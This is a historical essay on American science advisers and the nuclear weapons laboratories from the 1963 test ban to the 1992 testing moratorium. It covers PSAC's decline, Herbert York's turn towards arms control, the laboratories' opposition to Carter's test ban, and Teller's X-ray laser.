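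Answering the claim of a Soviet lead, McNamara conceded that the Soviets were ahead in bombs of tens of megatons. McNamara said the United States had repeatedly decided against building such bombs because smaller ones destroyed more for the same resources, and that below a few megatons, American weapons gave more yield for their weight than Soviet ones. Kistiakowsky pointed out that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, so the treaty's 90-day notice period for withdrawal would matter little.

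Teller had a better point about effects that underground tests could not reproduce. McNamara admitted that the laboratories could test a warhead's resistance to radiation underground but could not fully test its resistance to blast there. The witnesses who favoured the treaty replied that even atmospheric tests would leave great uncertainty, since nobody knew what a Soviet defence would look like.

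Scientists from the weapons laboratories were on both sides of the treaty debate. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported the treaty, while John Foster, then the director of Livermore, opposed it. Brown and York had both directed Livermore before him. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter that favoured the treaty, described most of the scientific witnesses as trying to keep to subjects they knew, but said Teller had also spoken about alliances and foreign policy. Thomas Kuchel, a Republican senator, asked the chemist Willard Libby how a layman should decide when the scientists and the generals disagreed. Libby told him he would have to make up his own mind.

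The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Fifteen supporters would have had to change sides for Teller to win.

### The price of ratification

The Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. They said instead that its military disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable", but made their support conditional on four safeguards:

- a comprehensive programme of underground tests
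- measures to keep the weapons laboratories vigorous
- readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere promptly if the Soviets broke the treaty
- better means of detecting foreign tests

Almost nobody at the hearings objected to these conditions. Some technical witnesses doubted that the treaty by itself required much more of this work. Several witnesses feared that the treaty and the safeguards together might speed up the arms race. Kennedy promised in writing to maintain an active weapons programme, and his administration said it would expand underground testing beyond what it had planned for the year.

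It kept that promise. The Department of Energy later counted 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992, including about two dozen joint tests with Britain. Roughly 330 came before the treaty and 720 after it. The average rose from about 18 a year before August 1963, or 22 excluding the moratorium, to about 25 a year afterwards.

The laboratories did lose the ability to test very large weapons in the air and to fire one warhead at another to study missile defence. The advisers who favoured restraint also gained a public health benefit that didn't depend on the number of tests, because the three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, although China and France continued. A government study tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

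However, the treaty did little to limit weapons development, and the laboratories gained more from the settlement than the advisers who had worked for a ban. In 1958 the laboratories had faced a possible end to all testing. In 1963 the advisers got tests moved underground, but in exchange the president committed to the laboratories' budgets and a permanent programme of tests. Much of the public opposition also disappeared, because most of the fallout had gone.

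### Johnson, Vietnam and missile defence

The hearings also changed how science advisers behaved. In *Presidential Advisors*, a joint interview The Harvard Crimson published after the Pentagon Papers leaked in 1971, Kistiakowsky recalled that scientists with access to secrets had hardly ever spoken publicly about security before 1963. He had qualms about testifying for the treaty, but did so because he was supporting the administration. In 1969, he and other former advisers gave similar public testimony opposing a president.

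Relations with the White House had begun to worsen before then. Wiesner and PSAC had opposed the rush to put men in space, which Lyndon Johnson had promoted as vice president, and Wiesner had also disagreed with him about a supersonic airliner. When Johnson became president in November 1963, he already saw the scientists as opponents. Donald Hornig, a Princeton chemist whom Kennedy had chosen to succeed Wiesner, inherited the quarrel. Simmons says Hornig had no real access to Johnson, wrote him memos that were too long, and angered him by trying to protect university research from the cost of the Vietnam War.

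The Vietnam War made matters worse. Kistiakowsky worked on a plan for an electronic barrier across the trails that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the south. He and his colleagues doubted it was feasible and argued over whether to show the plan to McNamara. He said they had thought of themselves as a "Loyal Opposition" working through official channels. He later cut his advisory ties with the Defense Department over the war, and Johnson was reportedly furious.

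In 1967 Johnson asked all the former science advisers and Pentagon research directors about a "thin" missile defence against China. Wiesner told The Harvard Crimson that they had opposed it "to a man". In his 1986 account, only General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured it at the meeting, and Wheeler admitted that he saw it as the start of a much bigger system. Johnson approved the thin system anyway. Wiesner thought Johnson was protecting himself from Republican attacks, and complained that McNamara had misused the advisers' position to support the decision.

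Something similar happened under Richard Nixon, who proposed a revised system called Safeguard. John Foster, by then the Pentagon's head of research, cited a report by a committee of outside scientists as support for the equipment. *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter on the missile defence debate in the book *Advice and Dissent*, quotes committee member Sidney Drell's reply that Foster had credited the committee with recommendations it never made. Advisers who kept silent could not correct such claims. The book argues that scientists who stay quiet to preserve their influence may end up with less of it, because an ill-informed Congress cannot hold the government to account.

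By 1969 four former presidential science advisers, Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and Hornig, had publicly opposed the missile defence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971). Nixon still got his system, though Wiesner believed the opposition had held its cost to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion.

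### The supersonic airliner and the end of PSAC

Nixon also wanted an American supersonic airliner. A White House panel chaired by Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and serving member of PSAC, rejected it on environmental and economic grounds, and the administration kept the report confidential. In 1970 Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress without disclosing the report. The Senate narrowly voted against the project in 1971. Garwin went further than Kistiakowsky and Wiesner, who had left the government before they testified against a president's programme.

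After his re-election in November 1972, Nixon asked PSAC's members for their resignations. In January 1973 he announced that he was abolishing the committee, the post of science adviser and the Office of Science and Technology, which staffed both. The director of the National Science Foundation took over some of the work.

There is good evidence that the White House was punishing dissent. Simmons thought the airliner issue had done PSAC the most damage, and that scientists' willingness to speak out on such issues was enough to "drive a President up the wall". After his political staff objected, Nixon had also withdrawn an offer to make Franklin Long, a chemist and critic of missile defence, head of the National Science Foundation. PSAC's members seem to have understood the problem, because in December 1972 they drafted a memorandum to Nixon saying that an advisory committee should keep its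 work confidential, "avoiding all public discussion and testimony".

But some members also thought the committee had stopped being useful. In a letter included in *Organization and Work of PSAC* (Friedman and Buchsbaum, 1972), a file of members' correspondence, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories wrote that it had "outlived its usefulness" as an adviser to the president, although it could still influence the departments. The sociologist James Coleman called most of the monthly meetings a waste of time because the briefings led to nothing. Garwin defended the committee and thought its greatest asset was free access to government agencies on the president's behalf, but added that the White House staff would have to let an occasional report reach the president.

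PSAC had also changed. Its early members were mostly physical scientists who had worked together during the war, and they concentrated on weapons and space. By 1972 its eighteen members came from many fields and studied subjects such as food, energy and youth. Eugene Skolnikoff, a former White House staff member, and Harvey Brooks, a former member of PSAC, argued in *Science Advice in the White House?* (1975) that the committee had foreseen almost every crisis of the 1970s in its reports without affecting policy. The energy report, for example, did not explain how a shortage would affect the economy or foreign policy. Skolnikoff and Brooks concluded that a president will ignore, and probably destroy, an advisory body that has political power independent of him.

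Punishment does not explain all of PSAC's decline, since the committee had lost much of its influence under Johnson, before Garwin testified. In the same reorganisation, Nixon also abolished the space council and the Office of Emergency Planning, neither of which had campaigned against him. Yet he could have tried to make PSAC more useful by giving it different work or different members. Members served four-year terms, so by the end of 1972 he had had time to replace nearly all of Johnson's appointees. Most likely, PSAC's poor access and scattered interests made it easy to abolish, and the public dissent gave Nixon a reason.

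Eisenhower's advisers had also fought the Pentagon, but in secret and usually on the president's behalf. Simmons described them as sympathetic to Eisenhower's goals. Their successors kept advising against expensive weapons on technical grounds after the presidents had started to want them. Skolnikoff and Brooks thought national security was where a president most needed scientific advice independent of the Defense Department. After 1973 the president no longer had a committee to provide it, while the department and the weapons laboratories kept their own scientists.

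## Herbert York's path from Livermore director to arms control advocate

By age 37, Herbert York had worked for a weapons laboratory, the White House science committee and the Pentagon. He first advised expanding the US nuclear arsenal and later advised restraint, so his career shows what happened to one man's influence when his advice changed.

### From Livermore to Geneva

Lawrence chose York, then 30, to run Livermore in 1952. In *Interview with Herbert F. York* (2007), York described their relationship as almost that of father and son. As a graduate student, York had used Berkeley's big cyclotron at night, and Lawrence came by about once a week to ask what he was doing.

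At Livermore, York promoted small, light battlefield weapons as well as large ones. He thought American technology had to make up for the greater numbers of the Soviet Union and China, which then seemed firmly allied. He was also willing to use salesmanship. After Sputnik's launch in October 1957, he played a recording of its beep for a visiting AEC official to reinforce the message that the laboratory's work had to change.

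York joined PSAC within months and left Livermore in March 1958 to become chief scientist of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had just set up for space and other advanced projects. At the end of the year he became the first director of defense research and engineering, the Pentagon's top technical post, which he held until April 1961. He then became the first chancellor of the University of California, San Diego. He stepped down in 1964 because he preferred being on the physics faculty, according to UC San Diego Library's *Herbert F. York Papers, 1939-2010*.

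He kept part-time government posts for most of the next two decades. Kennedy put him on an advisory committee of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1962, and he served on PSAC again from 1964 to 1967. In 1977 he became a consultant to the secretary of defense. He was then President Jimmy Carter's chief negotiator in talks with Britain and the Soviet Union on a comprehensive test ban. AIP dates this post to 1979–81, and the UC San Diego Library dates it to 1978–80. York remembered it as the last two years of Carter's term, which fits AIP's dates better.

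### When York changed his mind

York wrote about how his views changed in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) and in his memoir, *Making Weapons, Talking Peace* (1987). According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, he wrote that his view of nuclear weapons changed after he left Livermore for senior Pentagon posts. He was more specific in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1988*, where he described two turning points.

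York's first turning point came at the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in the winter of 1957–58. Until then he had thought about national security entirely in terms of military preparedness. He discovered that Eisenhower thought negotiation was equally necessary. After some months of study with the other members, York supported a ban on all nuclear tests. The second turning point came about three years later, when he concluded that the country's security problem had no technical solution.

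Teller remembered a faster change, writing that York "changed his mind about what the laboratory should be attempting to do" two weeks into his new job, according to the notes to Brotherhood of the Bomb. Teller was implying that York had simply adopted his new employer's opinions.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. York had been on PSAC for some time before he moved to the Pentagon, so Teller may have noticed only the end of a change that had taken months. In March 1958, the month he changed jobs, York advised Eisenhower to accept Khrushchev's offer of a testing moratorium, according to Arms Control Wonk. Teller was also writing about Livermore's work, while York's doubts about technology as a whole came later.

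New information about weapons can't explain the first change well, because York already knew more about warheads than most of PSAC's members. He did have new colleagues and a president whose aims he hadn't known. Arms Control Wonk adds that York hinted at another cause, a reaction against Teller's views. Teller's implication is partly right, since York did come to agree with the people he was working for.

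This is harder to say of the second change, because the Pentagon was spending heavily on the defences York decided were hopeless. Here he did have new information. In 1957 he served on the Gaither Panel, a committee on surprise attack, and expected the Soviets to have a very large number of missiles soon. He said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1986* (1986) that the government looked hard for these missiles from 1958 to 1960 and found only a few, at the test site. In 1960 he also went to Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha for a briefing on the first combined plan for nuclear war. Officers laid one transparency after another over the maps, and York compared the planned attack to strip mining the whole Soviet Union.

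His duties had changed too. He had promoted weapons to Washington while at Livermore, and now he dealt with the people promoting them, whom he found sincere, hard-working and difficult to refuse.

But the job did not change everyone who held it. Harold Brown and John Foster, who had also directed Livermore, succeeded York in turn as head of Pentagon research, and in 1969 Foster was arguing for the Safeguard missile defence. York had spent several months with Eisenhower's science advisers before joining the Pentagon, which may be why he read the same kind of evidence differently from Foster. One comparison can't prove this, since the two men differed in other ways and served different presidents.

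### More weapons and less security

York first made his argument to a wide public in a 1964 *Scientific American* article with Jerome Wiesner. They wrote that both sides faced "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", a passage that the ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted in *The tragedy of the commons* (1968). Each year the United States and the Soviet Union could do more damage to each other. The Pentagon could threaten retaliation, but nothing it built reduced the damage the Soviet Union could do.

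A working defence would have solved the problem, but York did not expect one, for several reasons. The attacker chooses when and where to strike, so the defender has to be ready all the time and can't practise against the real attack. The stockpiles were also so large that letting even a small fraction through would be a catastrophe. If one side fired 10,000 warheads and the other stopped 99 per cent of them, 100 would still arrive, the number that Wiesner had thought enough to deter a war.

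York also believed that missile defences would make offensive weapons more dangerous. He cited the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile drop several warheads on separate targets. McNamara had promoted it partly to counter a possible Soviet missile defence, but it also made a surprise attack easier to imagine. If each side has 1,000 missiles in silos with one warhead each, an attacker must use all of its missiles to target every enemy silo. With three warheads on each missile, it needs only 334. York pointed out that bombers and submarines would survive such an attack, but the possibility still frightened officials into asking for more weapons.

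He blamed much of this on people he called "hard sell technologists". In 1988 he said they studied the intelligence themselves, decided what the threat was, invented a weapon to meet it and sold the weapon to the government. The nuclear-powered aircraft was his best example. Its supporters in the Air Force, the AEC, two engine companies and the aviation press created a false impression that the Soviets were about to fly one.

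York thought the size of the forces was just as arbitrary. The Air Force had about 2,000 strategic bombers in the early 1950s, so planners wanted a comparable number of missiles. A hundred seemed too few and 10,000 too expensive, which left 1,000. He recalled seeing this figure in plans from 1952 and 1953, well before Minuteman existed, so those plans must have been for long-range missiles in general. Ten years later, after much systems analysis, McNamara settled on the same number of Minutemen. This is compatible with the political reason McNamara gave Wiesner, because it would have been hard to cut a number that everyone had expected for years.

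York argued that the United States had mostly set the rate and scale of the arms race, because it had more industry and more new ideas. He did not think it had caused the hostility with the Soviet Union. In the preface to his 1976 book on the hydrogen bomb, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he wrote that American policies had made the race advance faster "than was really necessary for America's own national security".

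York also wanted to keep nuclear weapons, but only to deter other nuclear weapons. He thought that would take between a few hundred and about 3,000, and each side then had about 25,000. He supported research on missile defence, though he expected little from it. Kirkus Reviews (1987) quotes his memoir's conclusion that peace through the threat of annihilation "cannot work forever" but that replacing it would take a long time.

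Some of York's evidence does not fit his argument. In *Race to Oblivion* he wrote that the technological side of the arms race had "a life of its own, almost independent of policy and politics". But in 1986 he said that von Neumann's committee had wanted an intercontinental missile for strategic reasons that were probably more important than the technology. He also wrote that the United States had built six types of long-range missile when three would have done, but later conceded that it had made sense to start several while nobody knew which would work.

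Among outside critics, Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, reportedly called the 1964 article outrageous and "dirty pool". The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected more generally that people had formed opinions about arms control from early facts about rockets and fusion weapons, such as the great inaccuracy of the first missiles, and had kept those opinions after the facts changed. York was at least partly an exception, since he recognised that greater accuracy had transformed the arms race and later changed his mind about the test ban itself. By 1988 he thought that new strategies and delivery systems were driving the race and that warhead designers were following, so stopping tests would do much less good than it would have in the 1950s.

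### Could the United States have waited for the hydrogen bomb?

In his 1976 book, *The Advisors*, York argued that Truman could have accepted the GAC's 1949 advice without putting the country in serious danger. In November 1952 Los Alamos tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, powerful enough to wreck most cities. The device the Soviets tested in August 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons, but it was not a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the kind that designers could enlarge almost without limit. Hans Bethe later considered York's treatment of this test highly accurate. The Soviets first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, and it yielded 1.6 megatons.

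The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb 33 months after Truman's decision. If it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken just as long, it would have had its first hydrogen bomb around May 1956, about six months after the Soviets. During those months, one Soviet hydrogen bomb could have destroyed about twice the area of one 500-kiloton American bomb, but the United States would have had far more bombs and aircraft to carry them.

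York still held this view in old age. York (2007), in *Interview with Herbert Frank York, July 18, 2004*, said the GAC had thought the existing stockpile could deter anything it needed to, and "They were right." He compared advanced warheads to automatic gearboxes in cars, which nobody needs but every manufacturer must offer once one does. He thought that without testing, a submarine missile might have carried four warheads instead of 12 or 16, and the world would have been almost as dangerous.

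One objection to York's argument is that he made it in 1976, knowing how long the Soviets had taken, while Truman had to decide without that knowledge. York himself said that great uncertainty about Soviet abilities and intentions had dominated the period. A six-month Soviet lead could also have mattered politically even if it changed little militarily. York had seen this happen with Sputnik, which frightened many officials and members of Congress, although he knew enough about American missiles not to be very worried himself.

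Missiles are a bigger problem for his argument. The forecast of light hydrogen bombs in March 1953 persuaded the Air Force's missile advocates, and nobody could have made it with much confidence without Los Alamos's work on the weapon. York answered that an ordinary atomic warhead would have been good enough for an intercontinental missile. If the historian Gainor is right that such warheads were too weak for the inaccurate missiles of the time, waiting would probably have delayed Atlas, and the Soviet missile that flew in 1957 might have had no American equivalent for a year or two. York's case is strong for the early 1950s, when both countries relied on bombers, but weaker for the years just after.

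### York's influence before and after

York's support for a test ban did not stop his rise. He got his most powerful post several months after he came to favour one.

| Measure | Livermore, 1952–58 | Washington, 1958–61 | After 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Laboratory director | Head of Pentagon research and engineering | Part-time advisory posts, then ambassador |
| Access | AEC officials and military officers | The president and the secretary of defense | Congress and arms control officials, then Carter's Pentagon |
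| Resources | 3,000 staff and $55 million a year by 1958 | Authority over the armed services' research | A university, later a research institute |
| Decisions changed | The Polaris warhead, with Teller | The Army's removal from space work | None that clearly depended on him |

His promotion is less surprising given that Eisenhower wanted both a test ban and someone to control the rivalry between the armed services, and York could help with both. York recalled hard arguments with the Army over ending its Jupiter missile and its space programme. He won on space but only partly on Jupiter, since the United States still deployed some of the missiles in Italy and Turkey.

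After 1961 York had much less power, mostly because he had gone back to a university, not because the government had shunned him. He was a trustee of two research organisations that worked for the Pentagon, and he advised JASON, a group of elite defence scientists that he had helped to set up. When an interviewer asked in 1988 whether he had stopped making weapons out of distaste, he said he had grown out of it and was still a "card carrying member" of the defence establishment.

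His advice nevertheless had less effect once presidents wanted something else. In 1969 and 1970 he testified to Congress against missile defence and MIRVs, but Nixon got his Safeguard missile defence system, and the United States began deploying missiles with MIRVs in 1970.

York returned to high office to negotiate the test ban Carter wanted, but the talks produced no treaty. In a 1988 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said the bureaucracy at home had frustrated him more than the Russians had. Every American proposal had to be settled in Washington first, and opponents there could use its complexity to hold everything up. York now needed the consent of other people, whose projects he had been able to refuse when he was head of Pentagon research.

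### Harold Brown and Michael May

Two other Livermore directors took part in arms control without breaking with the weapons establishment as publicly as York did. After testifying for the 1963 treaty, Harold Brown became secretary of the Air Force, a delegate to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, and Carter's secretary of defense. Michael May, who directed Livermore from 1965 to 1971, was a technical adviser in the 1974 negotiations for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. He was also a SALT delegate from 1974 to 1976.

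Their experience with weapons clearly helped. At the 1963 hearings, Brown could contradict Teller on missile defence as a former warhead designer who had run the same laboratory. A treaty limiting yields also required someone like May, who knew what designers could still do below the limit.

But the same credentials also helped opponents of arms control. Of Livermore's first five directors, York, Brown and May worked on arms control, while Teller and Foster opposed the 1963 treaty. Foster later ran Pentagon research for eight years. Scientists could also be heard on restraint without having run a weapons laboratory, as Rabi, Killian and Wiesner were when they advised presidents.

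The limits that Brown and May helped to negotiate or defend were also ones that a president already wanted, and they left the laboratories plenty to do. May remained on Livermore's staff until he retired in 1988, and the Defense Department gave him medals in 1975 and 1979. Under his direction, Livermore had developed warheads for the Spartan interceptor, part of the missile defence, and for the Poseidon missile, which carried MIRVs. York was testifying against both missile defence and MIRVs at the time. The Nixon and Ford administrations then sent May to negotiate with the Soviets, while York did not become a negotiator until the Carter administration. This was not necessarily a penalty for York's testimony, since he may not have wanted a post under Nixon, and May had more recent knowledge of warheads. But it does suggest that a weapons background got scientists a hearing for restraint that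 a president was already considering, and helped them much less if they wanted more restraint than that.

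## Teller and the weapons laboratories in later decisions, 1978 to 1996

In the summer of 1978 Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, spent almost two hours with President Carter. Carter wanted a comprehensive test ban, which would stop the underground explosions that the 1963 treaty had allowed. The two directors advised him against it. James Schlesinger, the secretary of energy, had arranged the meeting, and his department paid for both laboratories.

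### The reliability argument

By then the Soviet Union was no longer the main obstacle to a ban. In November 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to a three-year halt to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, according to Leonard (2017), whose thesis draws on Carter's presidential papers. In January 1978 the Americans accepted that a country could refuse an inspection. In June India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, said it would join a ban that made no exceptions for the nuclear powers.

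Kincade noted in *Banning nuclear tests* that the dispute in Washington had moved from Soviet cheating to the reliability of American warheads, and that the treaty's opponents were lobbying vigorously. The explosives, plastics and metals in a stored warhead slowly change, and a manufacturer may stop making a part the warhead needs. Engineers can take warheads apart and check most components without a nuclear explosion. But the laboratories argued that in some cases they could be confident in a repaired or altered warhead only if they exploded one.

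The laboratories also argued that their staff needed nuclear tests. An article printed alongside one by DeWitt (1983), a Livermore physicist who favoured a test ban, made this case well. It argued that the people who judged whether old warheads still worked also designed new ones, and that tests kept showing them how often their calculations were wrong. Without tests, officials would have less reason to trust their judgement, even if the laboratories kept experienced designers.

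If DeWitt is right that the directors met Carter in the summer, their opinion was affecting the debate before then. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) shows that the Chiefs had opposed a ban since March 1977. At a White House meeting on 2 May 1978, General David Jones explained that they opposed it because he doubted the United States could detect Soviet cheating, and because the laboratory directors had said they could not maintain enough confidence in the stockpile without tests. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, Jones admitted that the directors had a permanent ban in mind. The ban under discussion would last three or five years, and nobody had yet asked the directors about that.

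The Energy Department and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing at 3 to 5 kilotons during the ban, which they thought would be enough to solve reliability problems. But a treaty that allowed such tests would not have been comprehensive, and India would probably have refused to sign it.

### Who disputed it

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Carter why the laboratories had not been routinely testing stockpiled weapons if such tests were so important. He added that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode. The second point was weaker than it sounded, because the laboratories had exploded few weapons from the stockpile. Many of the Polaris warheads of the 1960s would have failed, but the Navy's one full test did not reveal the fault.

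That June, the Federation of American Scientists called the reliability argument "most misleading" because the laboratories had done little reliability testing and needed little. It also accused the laboratories' leaders of institutional blindness, saying they saw that a ban would slow their own design work but not that the United States had an interest in stopping the Soviet laboratories too.

In August three weapons scientists wrote to Carter to contradict the directors. Norris Bradbury had run Los Alamos for 25 years, Carson Mark had headed its theoretical division, and Richard Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. They argued that inspection and careful rebuilding would keep the weapons reliable.

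Herbert York, soon to be Carter's test ban negotiator, thought Bradbury and Garwin were right on the technical question. But he warned Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, that a ban would be unstable because American officials would keep worrying about what might be going wrong. In his interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, York said he had explored a quota of perhaps three tests a year instead. Nobody supported it, because people who wanted to test disliked a quota as much as a ban and people who wanted a ban thought it was too weak.

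The argument continued at Livermore for years. Kidder (1987), a physicist there, examined 14 weapon designs that supporters of testing often cited as having had problems. He concluded that factories could rebuild well-tested designs without further nuclear tests. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), the laboratory's own report, opened with a chapter on the need for nuclear testing.

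### How far the directors changed Carter's policy

About three years later, Agnew told Mulkin in *The View from San Diego* that he had no doubt he and Batzel had "turned Carter around". He said they had influenced Carter with facts, and that this was why Carter had not introduced the treaty as planned. He cited the number of enemies they had made on the other side as proof. DeWitt opposed Agnew's advice but also thought it had worked, and wrote that progress towards a treaty stopped after the visit.

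The changes in Carter's position suggest a smaller effect:

| When Carter decided, 1978 | Length of the ban | Kiloton tests during the ban | What would happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May | Indefinite, with a right to withdraw | None | The ban would continue |
| 20 May | Five years | None | Limited safety and reliability tests, unless a safeguards programme made them unnecessary |
| By 11 July | Three years | None | Tests would resume, unless safeguards made them unnecessary |

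The biggest retreat, from an indefinite ban to five years, came in May. The State Department and the arms control agency had proposed it to win over the Energy Department and the Joint Chiefs. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that on 12 June Schlesinger said the choice between three and five years would become crucial if Carter would not allow kiloton tests. The Joint Chiefs then asked for three years, and Carter agreed. The directors may have helped bring about this second retreat, from five years to three, if they saw Carter before 11 July.

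They did not get the kiloton tests. The State Department's *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, which Carter marked "ok", allowed only experiments that released less energy than 100 pounds of explosive. Carter also kept negotiating, and in September he had his delegation offer the Soviets a three-year ban.

The delay that did most to kill the test ban treaty came instead from Carter's political advisers, who feared that a Senate fight over it would damage SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles and bombers. In July Carter wrote that SALT was more important and that the test ban would not go to the Senate first "under any circumstances". SALT II was still waiting for a vote when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The National Security Archive attributes the test ban's failure both to the collapse of détente (the easing of US-Soviet tension) and to opposition from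 the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories.

The directors' written opinion probably mattered more than their two hours with Carter, because Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs could cite it in every meeting and Vance had no laboratory to certify the opposite. DeWitt thought that no president would sign a comprehensive test ban if he believed it would make the country's weapons unreliable. If he was right, the laboratories had something close to a veto as long as officials believed them.

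Agnew had persuaded Kennedy, against military opposition, to fit electronic locks to nuclear warheads so that nobody who seized one could set it off. He thought people trusted laboratory directors because the directors had nothing personal to gain. But DeWitt pointed out that even if a director gained nothing himself, his laboratory depended on weapons work. He cited the congressional testimony of General William Hoover, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programme. Hoover compared the programme to a corporation with about 35,000 employees, invited the friendly subcommittee to think of itself as the board of directors, and said he wanted more tests and about 15 per cent more research staff.

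Under Carter, the laboratories did better on weapons than on energy policy, where Agnew complained that the administration had ignored them. Late in Carter's term, his advisers recommended about 20 tests a year, partly because Congress was worried that the Soviets were testing more, according to the State Department. Donald Kerr, who had argued the Energy Department's case against the ban, succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos in 1979.

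### Teller, Reagan and the X-ray laser

Teller's influence was more personal. In the 1960s York asked Eisenhower whom he had in mind when he warned of a scientific and technological elite in his farewell address. Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. York remembered both men constantly bringing Eisenhower inventions and claiming the country would be doomed if it didn't build them, though they usually had to reach him through other people. Ronald Reagan was more receptive, and in September 1982 he met Teller at the White House.

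Teller told him about the X-ray laser, a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to destroy missiles in flight. An ordinary laser strengthens light by bouncing it between mirrors. X-rays of the necessary power would destroy any mirror, so the beam has to build up in a single pass along a thin rod. The bomb's radiation strips electrons from the atoms in the rod and leaves many in a high-energy state. When one of these atoms emits an X-ray, that X-ray makes other atoms emit identical X-rays in the same direction. The pulse leaves the rod before the explosion destroys it. Designers hoped to surround one bomb with many rods, each pointed at a different missile.

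The rod's shape limits how narrow the beam can be. A beam from a rod 0.1 millimetres wide and 5 metres long spreads by roughly the width divided by the length:

0.0001 m / 5 m = 0.00002 radians

At 3,000 kilometres, the beam would be about 60 metres across, much wider than a missile, so most of its energy would miss. Each rod would also have to point at its target with about the same precision just before the bomb exploded. A thinner rod would not necessarily help, because diffraction, the spreading of waves from a narrow source, would widen the beam again.

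Livermore first tested the principle underground in Nevada in November 1980. DeWitt reported that Teller and his Livermore colleague Lowell Wood asked Reagan for about $200 million a year for the laser and related systems. DeWitt objected that developing the laser into a weapon would require a test in space, which would probably violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and that the Soviets could confuse its aim cheaply, for example by releasing scraps of metal near a missile. His main objection was that the laboratories would need years or decades of tests to develop it, which would rule out a test ban. York dismissed Teller's "third generation" of nuclear weapons, which included the laser, as "just salesmanship".

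### Would Reagan have acted without Teller?

On 23 March 1983, six months after the meeting, Reagan asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) followed. Teller was at the White House that evening, and many accounts treat him as SDI's inventor.

Reagan had other reasons to want missile defence. In 1979 he visited the headquarters in Colorado where the military watched for attacks on North America, and learned that the country could not stop even one incoming missile. His party's 1980 platform called for missile defence. A separate group led by Daniel Graham, a retired general, was lobbying for interceptors in space that used no nuclear explosives. In February 1983 the Joint Chiefs recommended more attention to defence, partly because Congress was resisting a new offensive missile.

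But Teller had influenced some of these people too. He had briefed Reagan on missile defence at Livermore in 1967, when Reagan was governor of California. He had recommended George Keyworth, a Los Alamos physicist, as presidential science adviser. He had met Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's top officer, shortly before Watkins pressed the Joint Chiefs to support missile defence.

Reagan had wanted a missile defence programme for years and had military support, so he would probably have announced one without Teller. Teller helped convince him that physicists could build it. But Reagan disliked nuclear weapons and preferred a defence that did not use them, so most of SDI's money went to non-nuclear technologies, and the programme was not built around Teller's own weapon.

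### Woodruff's objections

The quarrel over the X-ray laser began inside Livermore. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth that the laser was entering its engineering phase, meaning the physics was largely settled. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, thought this was wrong and drafted a letter correcting it, but Batzel would not let him send it.

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, about a more advanced version. He said that one device the size of an executive's desk might shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force (about 1,400 missiles) if the missiles flew into its field of view. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel again refused to send it. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985, and the letters became public two years later.

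The measurements were also in doubt by then. The detectors used beryllium reflectors, and physicists found that the bomb's radiation could make the reflectors emit X-rays. Some of the brightness that Livermore had attributed to the laser might therefore have come from the instruments. Los Alamos scientists were among the critics, so officials again had a second opinion from a rival laboratory.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined Woodruff's complaint in 1988. Its report, which did not clearly favour either man, set out Woodruff's view that Teller's letters were too optimistic and technically wrong, but found that other laboratory officials had made similarly hopeful statements. If so, the problem went beyond Teller. The laboratory was asking for money, so it had reasons to describe its best hopes, and its director had little reason to send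 the government a letter that lowered them.

Teller's reputation gave his letters more weight than Woodruff's drafts had, although Woodruff was responsible for the work. By the late 1980s Teller and Wood were promoting Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small orbiting interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them. Despite Teller's influence, the X-ray laser programme never produced a weapon, and the government ended it in 1992. The government had spent about $30 billion on SDI by 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed and reduced it.

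### The moratorium and the price of a test ban

The laboratories faced a greater threat when the Cold War ended, because the armed services stopped ordering new warheads. In September 1992 Congress voted to suspend nuclear tests for nine months, allow up to 15 more over the next three years, and then stop them unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush objected to the measure but signed it because it was part of a spending bill he wanted. Clinton extended the suspension in July 1993, so the laboratories carried out none of the 15 tests.

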